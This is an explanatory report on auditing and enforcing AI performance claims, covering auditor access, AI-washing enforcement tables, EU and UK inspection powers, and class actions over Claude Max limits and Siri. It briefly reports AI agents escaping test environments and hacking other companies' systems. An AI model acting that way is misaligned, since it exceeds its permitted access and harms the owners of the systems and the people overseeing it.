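An inspector with access to the company's systems could avoid most of these problems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing its flaws. The paper distinguishes white-box access, which covers the weights and internal calculations, from outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documents, internal test results and details of how the company runs the model. Outside-the-box access is more useful for detecting misrepresentation, because settings and code would show a cut in effort or a change in routing.

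Suppose an inspector visits Larkspur and draws a random sample of last month's customer requests. Larkspur couldn't have recognized these as a test, since ordinary customers sent them. If it had secretly sent 1% of requests to a smaller model, a sample of 300 log entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. No black-box method described here comes close to that. The inspector could also rerun the requests on the launch snapshot to see whether quality had fallen. This kind of inspection depends on accurate logs and rules to protect the privacy of customers' conversations.

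Companies worry that inspectors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting inspectors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. The inspectors would have legal duties like those of financial auditors. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that different auditors could examine different parts of a company, so that none sees everything.

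Black-box tests would still be useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. An inspector who read only documents might approve a model that customers never receive. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that results from sampling alone deserve limited confidence, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

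*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much inside access helps auditors. One experiment used 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two classes. The auditor had to work out whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive here. When the auditor only had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than inside access did. The models were far simpler than a chatbot, but the experiment suggests that outsiders most need inside access when they suspect the company of manipulating the evidence.

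In practice, companies have given investigators much less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

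## What have regulators done, and what can they inspect?

Regulators can order a company to hand over records that customers and researchers would not otherwise see. Since 2024, American agencies have opened a growing number of cases over AI claims, mostly against small firms whose advertising was easy to check.

In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers that claimed to use AI they didn't have. That September the Texas Attorney General settled with a company that sells AI to hospitals, and the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. In 2025 the SEC acted against a company whose shares had traded on Nasdaq (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). In April 2025 the Justice Department criminally charged the former head of Nate, a shopping app.

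| Company | Agency and date | Claim | What the agency found or alleged | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such AI | $225,000 | Censure, and an order not to repeat the violation |
| Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 | The same |
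| Pieces Technologies | Texas Attorney General, September 2024 | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | None | Must explain how it calculates such figures |
| Evolv | FTC, November 2024 | Its scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons and flagged laptops | None | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Presto | SEC, January 2025 | Its drive-through system eliminated human order-taking | People abroad entered most of the orders | None | An order not to repeat the violation |
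| DoNotPay | FTC, February 2025 | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested the product against human lawyers | $193,000 | Must notify past subscribers |
| Nate | Justice Department, April 2025 | AI completes purchases in the app | Automation was "effectively zero percent" | No settlement | Criminal charges against its former chief executive |
| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | None | Must hold evidence for its claims and email customers |
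| Growth Cave | FTC, January 2026 | Software automates nearly all the work of running an online course | Users did much of the work by hand | Judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended | Ban on selling business opportunities |
| Air AI | FTC, March 2026 | AI replaces a full-time phone agent, and buyers earn large sums | The tool often failed at basic tasks | $18 million judgment, with $50,000 to pay | The same ban |
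| Cox Media Group | FTC, May 2026 | AI targets ads using conversations that smart devices overhear | It resold email lists and used no voice data | $880,000 | No false claims about its marketing services |

Almost all of these cases settled without a court weighing the evidence. The companies that settled with the SEC neither admitted nor denied its findings. Pieces denies that it broke the law or misstated its error rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Prosecutors would have to prove the charges over Nate at trial.

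### How the agencies built their cases

Testing the product was enough to check Workado's accuracy claim. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text". The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and independent testing on general text gave 53%, close to chance. A gap of 45 points takes very few samples to confirm.

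The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never checked whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer and had hired no lawyers to review its work. Under the substantiation rule, that was a violation whatever the quality of the legal advice, so the FTC didn't have to test the chatbot.

The Pieces claim would be much harder to support. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains that Texas required Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises and disclose how it calculates the result. Texas didn't publish a corrected figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces could choose to have an independent auditor substantiate its figures. The same terms would require a large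 model developer to put the effort setting and model version beside every benchmark score.

Internal messages were decisive in the Presto case. Presto told investors that its system handled more than 95% of orders without "intervention", but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Workers in the Philippines and India typed in every order that the first version of Presto's own system received. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. Executives knew that the wording was a problem, and in January 2023 one objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

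Drive-through customers could not have discovered that Presto relied on people, because their orders arrived correctly. Presto explained this reliance in detail only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. The SEC imposed no fine because of the company's poor finances and its cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025).

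Prosecutors describe even greater secrecy at Nate. They allege that its chief executive, Albert Saniger, restricted access to the dashboard showing how many purchases the software had automated and told employees the data was a "trade secret". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had raised over $40 million, according to GMA Network's account of the charges. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years (Morris, 2025).

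Outsiders exposed flaws in Evolv's scanners before the FTC acted. The BBC reported in 2022 on tests showing that the scanners couldn't reliably detect guns or bombs. IPVM, a company that analyzes security products, had obtained the results through a freedom of information request. In October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone used to stab a student. School officials then raised the system's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

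The FTC also alleged that Evolv had helped design a supposedly independent test report and removed negative findings from it, according to Loeb & Loeb. The FTC and Evolv settled 25 months after the stabbing. Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was investigating, Government Technology reported. Holyoak (2024), then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but objected to letting schools cancel their contracts.

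Much of the evidence against Air AI came from its customers' experiences. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes one buyer who spent months building a phone agent to show to a construction company. The agent hung up on people, read out parts of the script meant only for the software, and invented answers. Customers paid up to $100,000 for a license to resell this technology, and the FTC said the company took in roughly $19 million in total.

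Cox Media sold its "Active Listening" service to small businesses that wanted local advertising. The FTC noted that the service would itself have been illegal if it had worked as described, because nobody had properly consented to the listening. Cox Media said it had discontinued the product and that an outside vendor had supplied the promotional material, according to Quartz (2026). The FTC finalized the settlement in August 2026 (The Desk, *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product*, 2026). Cox Media neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

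The FTC also charged two small marketing firms with giving Cox Media the sales pitches it used to deceive customers. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) describes this as the revival of an older doctrine that makes suppliers liable for giving others the means to deceive, and notes that many recent cases involve claims made to businesses. Both points matter for AI models, which companies often buy through an API and resell inside their own products. A model maker that gave those companies false performance figures to pass on could be liable along with them.

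### Small firms and checkable claims

Most of the companies in the table are small, and their claims are about what a product can do or whether the technology exists. No case involves which of several models answered a request, how much usage a subscription included, or whether a product got worse after launch. An agency could settle most of the disputed facts with a simple test, a payroll record or a few emails.

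In several cases AI was only a small part of the alleged deception. According to the FTC, Growth Cave took about $50 million from customers, mainly by promising them easy income from online courses. Its claim about automation was one of many sales pitches. The FTC has brought similar cases over "AI-powered" online stores, including one against Click Profit that led to more than $20 million in judgments against its founders, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025). These are traditional get-rich-quick schemes marketed as AI, so they provide little evidence of how the FTC would handle a dispute over model quality.

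This also makes the number of cases hard to interpret. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases that the FTC began in 2025 alone. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) counts only three that the FTC filed between April 2025 and early February 2026. The two counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions.

The pattern doesn't show that large companies are more honest. Small firms have less reputation to lose, so they may make more false claims, but they are also cheaper to sue and more likely to settle. Large companies have lawyers who check their wording. But size alone doesn't protect a company that makes a checkable claim. It didn't protect Evolv, which had scanners in more than 800 schools, or Cox Media, a major broadcaster.

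### The largest AI developers

Regulators began to scrutinize the leading AI companies seriously in 2026, but mainly over safety. In September 2025 the FTC had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they assess the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026).

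Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands too ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC uses these demands to gather information, and they don't mean it has found a violation.

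Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026).

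The same law on deceptive practices covers claims about a product's safety and claims about its performance, but either can be true when the other is false, so regulators need different evidence for each. If Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, advertised Max as "safe for teenagers", regulators would look for injured users and for warnings that Larkspur's staff ignored. To test "Max solves 90% of physics problems", they would look for benchmark results and records of the settings used.

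An investigation of safety can still produce evidence about quality. Records of safeguards such as OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests, or Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, would show when customers didn't get what they had chosen. But nothing in these public accounts suggests that the FTC or the states accuse either company of secretly delivering a cheaper model.

### The FTC under Ferguson

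The FTC has dropped one of its AI cases since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in 2025. The case was against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could generate detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with giving subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and its order barred the company from selling any service for writing reviews. The commission approved the case 3–2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, both commissioners at the time, voting against it.

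In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, saying the original complaint didn't meet the legal standard.

The reversal doesn't affect the rules on advertised quality, because the Rytr dispute was over whether a seller is responsible when customers might use a working tool to lie. Nobody had accused Rytr of overstating what its product could do. Ferguson has taken a harder line on sellers that lie about the tool itself. In December 2025 he said AI companies "not infrequently" made "wildly inaccurate" claims, according to DLA Piper. In April 2026 he testified to the Senate that the FTC's policy was to encourage growth in AI by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

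Commissioners unanimously approved the Workado, Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media settlements, all after the change of leadership, which supports this account. But a policy of pursuing "bad actors" could still lead the agency to focus on obvious frauds rather than on a reputable company that quietly lowers a setting.

### Tesla's product names

In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both systems could steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The DMV licenses carmakers and dealers and can suspend those licenses for misleading advertising.

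The DMV also objected to a passage on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that it had always told drivers to supervise the car. It also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case violated Tesla's freedom of speech.

Tesla renamed its more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024, before there was a ruling. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that Tesla's marketing had been misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

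The DMV adopted the decision in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of the term "Autopilot" or face a sales suspension. Tesla responded that no customer had complained.

In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature in the United States and Canada. New cars still had cruise control that adjusts to traffic, but buyers who wanted the car to steer itself within its lane had to pay for Full Self-Driving. On February 17 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla also sued to overturn the finding that it had broken the law.

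The threat worked without a fine, probably because California is Tesla's largest American market and a month without sales there would have been expensive. Tesla still took three years and seven months to comply after the accusation. The DMV compared the names with Tesla's own instructions to drivers, so it didn't have to measure how well the software drove. Proving that a model has become slightly worse is much harder.

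No agency licenses chatbot sales in this way, so the FTC cannot make an equivalent threat. But the reasoning about names could also apply to chatbots, because a regulator could compare the name of an effort setting, such as "Maximum", with the company's technical documents.

### Cases outside the United States

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. It alleged that DeepSeek hadn't warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to display clearer warnings, including in Italian.

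The case concerned an omission, so the authority didn't need to measure how often DeepSeek's answers were wrong. Users got a better warning but didn't learn the error rate.

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions in Australia and raised the price of the annual personal plan by 45%, from A$109 to A$159. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep the old plan at the old price. Subscribers would discover this option only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologized the following month and offered refunds.

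The Australian regulator could build its case from Microsoft's emails to customers and the cancellation page. The same approach would work for usage limits and plan changes at an AI company, because the company has to tell customers about them in some form.

### What an agency can compel

In the United States, the FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It can require documents, written answers, physical objects and testimony under oath. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. In November 2023 the commissioners authorized these demands in investigations of AI products for ten years, so staff don't need a new vote for each investigation. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, as it did with companion chatbots,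 even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation.

Suppose the FTC doubts Larkspur's claim that every reply comes from Max. It could demand:

- the routing logs for March
- every change to the default settings since launch
- internal messages that mention sending requests to a smaller model
- a written list of all the models that answered subscribers
- testimony from the engineer in charge of the servers

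The FTC wouldn't need the weights. It could buy a subscription and test Max like any other customer, though this has the same weaknesses as other black-box tests. It has no routine right to enter Larkspur's offices and run experiments on its systems. Company engineers would normally extract the records, so investigators would have to check that nothing was missing. State attorneys general have similar powers to demand evidence, and federal prosecutors can also obtain search warrants.

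**In the United Kingdom**, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require information by written notice when it investigates a breach of consumer law. It can also make test purchases and inspect business premises, in some cases with a warrant.

Under separate rules for the most powerful digital companies, the CMA can order a firm to perform a specified test or demonstration. This power would be ideal for checking an AI model, but Parliament created it to protect competition in digital markets, not to police advertising. The UK government's AI Security Institute has the skill to test leading models, but it works largely by agreement with developers and doesn't enforce consumer law.

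**In the European Union**, the European Commission has the most direct access to models. The AI Act (2024) lets it demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

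The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). It can also fine a provider for refusing to give it access to a model.

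The first formal cases may concern security. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

National authorities enforce the EU's rules on misleading advertising. They can demand information, inspect premises and buy a product under a false identity to test it. Using a false identity helps when sellers recognize testers' accounts. But these authorities don't have the Commission's right to examine a model through its source code.

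### Why the powers fall short

**Staff and expertise** limit how many cases an agency can bring. In its 2026 budget, the FTC planned for about 1,100 employees to handle mergers, monopolies and every kind of consumer fraud. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. An agency can hire outside experts for a large case, but someone first has to recognize that a complaint about "lazy" answers might point to a change in routing.

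The legal standard also needs technical work. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) observes that nobody has settled what counts as adequate evidence for a claim about AI performance. This didn't matter in the Workado case, because a score of 53% would fail any reasonable standard. But if a model advertised at 90% scored 87%, each side could call experts who disagreed about the choice of test questions and settings.

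Trade secrecy rarely lets a company refuse an agency's demand outright. US law requires the FTC to protect confidential business information, and the AI Act has similar rules that cover source code. But because of secrecy, lawyers can spend months negotiating who may see which files, and the public may never learn what investigators found. In that case, customers can't use the evidence in their own lawsuits, and independent researchers can't check the agency's conclusions.

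**Models change faster than cases end.** The three changes behind Claude Code's decline in 2026 lasted less than seven weeks from the first release to the last fix. OpenAI's accidental cut to "Extended" thinking lasted 25 days. Evolv's case took more than two years from the stabbing to the settlement, and its scanners were physical machines that stayed in place. If an agency contacted Larkspur a year after a suspected cut, the company might no longer be running the relevant version and might have deleted its logs.

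A demand from an agency normally obliges a company to preserve relevant records, but it can't bring back records that are already gone. Workado's settlement requires it to keep the evidence behind its accuracy claims. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but each violation of a final order can bring a fine of up to $53,088. Other sellers have a strong reason to keep the tests that support their advertising, since they may have to hand them over, but less reason to keep logs that might show how a product got worse.

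**The strongest inspection powers serve purposes other than checking advertised quality.** The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them, to respect copyright, and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. The rule closest to advertised quality requires providers to give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Subscribers who receive less reasoning than before have no comparable right under these rules.

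If Larkspur lowered Max's default effort across Europe without disclosing it, the Commission might have the technical access to confirm the cut but no rule on general-purpose models that clearly forbids it. A national consumer authority could treat the failure to disclose as a misleading omission, but it would have to prove the cut from Larkspur's documents and from test accounts.

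## What can class actions achieve?

A customer who loses a few dollars has no reason to sue. The silent cut by Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, costs each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month, or $12 a year. Together they lose $120 million a year. Filing a case in an American federal court costs about $400 before lawyers' and experts' fees, so nobody would sue alone and Larkspur would pay nothing.

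A class action lets a few subscribers sue on behalf of all of them. The lawyers usually cover the costs and take a share of whatever they recover. If they recovered $12 million of a $120 million loss, a 25% share would bring them $3 million, which would make it worth hiring an expert to test the model.

### From complaint to settlement

A case starts with a **complaint**, in which the named plaintiffs set out what the company did, which laws it broke and whom they want to represent. Federal courts can hear most consumer class actions in which the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is in dispute and at least one member comes from a different state than the company.

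The company usually answers with a **motion to dismiss**. The judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. No one has tested any evidence at this point.

If the case survives, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. For a closed model, this is often the first time customers can get server logs or internal messages.

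The judge then decides whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone else, a step called **certification**. The plaintiffs must show that the members' claims share important questions, and that these outweigh the questions that differ from person to person. This is easier to show if every subscriber saw the same sales page than if each saw a different advertisement.

Most certified cases end in a settlement. Because a settlement binds people who took no part in the case, a judge has to approve it twice. After preliminary approval, class members receive notice and can object or opt out. The judge then holds a hearing and decides whether to give final approval.

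### *Kahn v. Anthropic*

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic sold two versions of its Claude Max subscription, for $100 and $200 a month. It advertised them as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which cost $17 to $20. Karl Kahn, a subscriber, sued in June 2026, and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined him. They allege that the plans gave far less usage over a full week than advertised.

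The dispute arises because Claude has two limits, one for each five-hour session and one for each week. Suppose a Pro subscriber can use 1 unit of computing per session and 20 units per week. A Max 20x subscriber gets 20 units per session, as advertised. But if the Max weekly limit is only six times Pro's, or 120 units, it runs out after six full sessions, whereas the Pro subscriber gets 20 full sessions. Kahn similarly reports that one fully used session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance.

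Kahn's *Class Action Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) takes its weekly figures from emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025 to announce the weekly limits. Each email told subscribers how many hours of use most people on their own plan could expect, so a subscriber who received only one email could not compare the plans. Kahn's lawyers put the figures for the three plans side by side. The table shows those for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models then available, with the price per hour calculated from a Pro price of $20 and 4.3 weeks to a month.

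| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised use | Weekly hours | Weekly use compared with Pro | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | | 40–80 | | 6–12 cents |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 times Pro | 140–280 | 3.5 times | 8–17 cents |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 times Pro | 240–480 | 6 times | 10–19 cents |

The hours can exceed the 168 in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code at once.

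Anthropic also told buyers that they would save 50% by choosing the larger Max plan. This is correct per session, because the larger plan costs $10 for each Pro-sized share of use ($200 ÷ 20) and the smaller one costs $20 ($100 ÷ 5). Per week, however, the larger plan costs about $33 per share ($200 ÷ 6) and the smaller one about $29. On these figures, a customer who upgraded to save money paid about 17% more for each hour.

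Anthropic could exploit weaknesses in these numbers at trial. They are estimates for "most" users of one model, and Kahn bought his Max plans in January and April 2026, months after the emails. The Pro email gave no hours for the stronger Opus 4 model, so Kahn's lawyers assumed that Pro users got a fifth of the Max 5x amount, which put the larger plan at six to eight times Pro.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session and pointed out that its website disclosed both limits. On the sales page, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a qualifying statement, and a help page explained the sessions. Anthropic also argued it had never promised a fixed amount of usage, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

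Magistrate Judge Alex Tse was not persuaded. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, issued on November 6, 2026, he reasoned that people who pay by the month could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much use per month. The note on the sales page said only that limits applied, and the explanation that the multiples were per session was two links away, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) recounts. His rulings on the individual claims were mixed:

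| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), Smith | Goes ahead |
| CLRA, Kahn | Dismissed, because he gave too little detail to show personal rather than commercial use |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| Unfair competition and false advertising statutes | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening limits during billing periods | Dismissed |

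Tse gave the plaintiffs until December 2 to revise the dismissed claims. If they didn't, Anthropic had to answer the existing complaint by December 16.

Tse decided only that the plaintiffs' reading of the advertising was plausible, and he had to accept their version of the facts. He did not find that Anthropic deceived anyone. Anthropic can still bring evidence that most buyers understood the limits, or that the plans delivered more than the emails suggest. The court has not certified a class. Kahn wants to represent everyone in the United States who personally bought a Max plan on Claude's website or desktop app since April 9, 2025.

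Anthropic argued that a Max subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service", which would have put it outside the CLRA. Tse rejected this argument, at least for now, and that part of the order could matter to other AI companies.

### *Landsheft v. Apple*

Apple presented a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, at its developer conference in June 2024. The new Siri was supposed to draw on a user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier, and it answered immediately.

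Apple promoted the Siri features when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, but they weren't ready. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) recounts that Apple postponed them in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for several months. Peter Landsheft sued Apple the same month, alleging that buyers had paid too much for their phones.

In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, ruled on the "Available Now" banner described earlier. It found that the banner led people to expect that the new Siri would be available when the iPhone 16 went on sale, and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with part of the finding but agreed to comply. The watchdog can't fine a company or compensate buyers.

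In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) quotes the company as saying it settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features". The settlement covers the iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro and 16 Pro Max. Owners qualify if they live in the United States, bought the phone there between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025, and didn't resell it.

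Claimants receive a baseline payment of $25 for each eligible phone, which can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on how many people claim. Lake reports a calculation by TidBITS, a newsletter about Apple, based on about 37 million eligible phones. The highest and lowest payments in that calculation both imply that about $175 million will be left after lawyers' fees and other costs, and the middle row of the table uses the same sum.

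| Valid claims | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 |
| 2.9 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |

The plaintiffs' experts estimated that buyers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone. In November 2026 the class lawyers told the court that people who claimed would probably get at least that much. They can be fully compensated only because most owners won't claim. An overpayment of $61.06 on 37 million phones comes to about $2.3 billion, so the settlement covers roughly 11% of the estimated loss.

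The class lawyers had reasons to accept less than the full amount. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026) reports that they told the court Apple had marketed the phones through many unconventional channels, and that the features' eventual release date added uncertainty. Both would have made a trial harder, because buyers who saw different advertisements, or none, may not belong in one class, and a feature that arrives late is worth more than one that never arrives. The lawyers also said Apple expected to deliver more of the Siri features at no extra cost.

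The settlement isn't final. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) after a hearing on July 8. Owners have until December 21, 2026 to file claims, and the final hearing is on February 24, 2027. If the judge approves the settlement, payments go out 60 days after it takes effect. Under the *Landsheft v Apple settlement agreement*, even an appeal over only the lawyers' fees would delay the effective date. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 will therefore wait at least two and a half years for the money.

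### Degraded service and mid-term cuts

Kahn and Landsheft could each compare an advertisement with something the company itself had published. Two other suits allege that quality declined after customers had paid. In *Pascual v. Anthropic*, the plaintiff alleges that Anthropic degraded its service. In a suit against Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, the plaintiff alleges that the company cut what subscribers received partway through a prepaid term.

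Claims over degraded service are hard to prove because the plaintiff has to show both that quality fell and that the seller had promised something better. Anthropic's account of the faults it fixed in April 2026 would help a plaintiff show that quality fell, but not that the company had promised better. Without a specific promise about quality, a plaintiff would have to argue that the seller had a duty to disclose the decline.

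A mid-term cut is easier to document, because subscribers can count what they have lost. The size of the loss depends heavily on the length of the term. Suppose Larkspur halves its message allowance, and one customer pays $20 a month while another has paid $240 for a year. The monthly customer can cancel, and loses at most about $10. If the annual customer is three months into the year, they have paid $180 for the remaining nine months and lose about half of that, or $90.

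A seller will answer that its terms allow it to change the service. The *Kahn* ruling gives that defense some support, since Tse dismissed the claim about limits that Anthropic tightened during billing periods. A customer who prepaid for a year has a stronger argument that the change was unfair, because they can't leave at the end of the month.

### What stands in the way

Arbitration clauses can prevent class actions. They require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and they usually include a class waiver, which requires each customer to proceed alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such waivers. The customers in that case were disputing a $30.22 charge, which few people would arbitrate alone.

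AI companies differ on whether customers can sue in court. Anthropic's consumer terms, which Kahn quotes in his complaint, send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and Google's 2024 general terms send them to the courts of Santa Clara County. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers require arbitration and waive class actions, unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening an account. If OpenAI had sold a plan with the same wording as Claude Max, most of its subscribers probably couldn't have joined a suit like Kahn's.

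A company's arbitration clause may not protect its business partners. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Arbitration clauses also don't bind the FTC or state attorneys general, who never agreed to them.

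Lawyers can partly get around class waivers through mass arbitration, in which thousands of customers file separate claims at the same time. The company normally pays most of the fees. At $1,500 per case, 10,000 claims would cost it $15 million before any hearing. OpenAI's terms weaken this tactic by grouping similar claims into batches of up to 50. With one fee per batch, the same claims would cost $300,000.

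The usual measure of loss in a false advertising case is the **price premium**, the difference between what customers paid and what the product would have cost if the seller had told the truth. Economists often estimate it with a survey in which people choose between versions of a product with different features and prices.

Suppose such a survey finds that people would pay $30 a month for Larkspur Max if it solved 90% of physics problems, but only $27 if it solved 78%. The lawyers would claim $3 a month for each subscriber. Larkspur could reply that its rivals all charge $30 too, so it would have charged the same with an honest figure. AI sellers are especially well placed to make this argument, because they tend to keep the same round monthly prices when their models change.

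In *Kahn*, the size of the loss depends on how it is calculated. Max 20x subscribers paid $200 a month for 20 times Pro's usage and allegedly got six times. If they were paying only for usage, they received 30% of what they paid for and lost $140 a month. If they should have paid Pro's rate of $20 for each multiple, they owed $120 and lost $80 a month. Anthropic could argue that customers valued the long sessions most, which would make the loss smaller still.

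Courts can reject the theory that buyers paid a price premium even when the advertising may have misled them. In *Noriega v. Abbott Laboratories*, a New York case over PediaSure, a children's nutrition drink, that theory failed in June 2026 even though the product's "growth" claims might have suggested that it made children taller.

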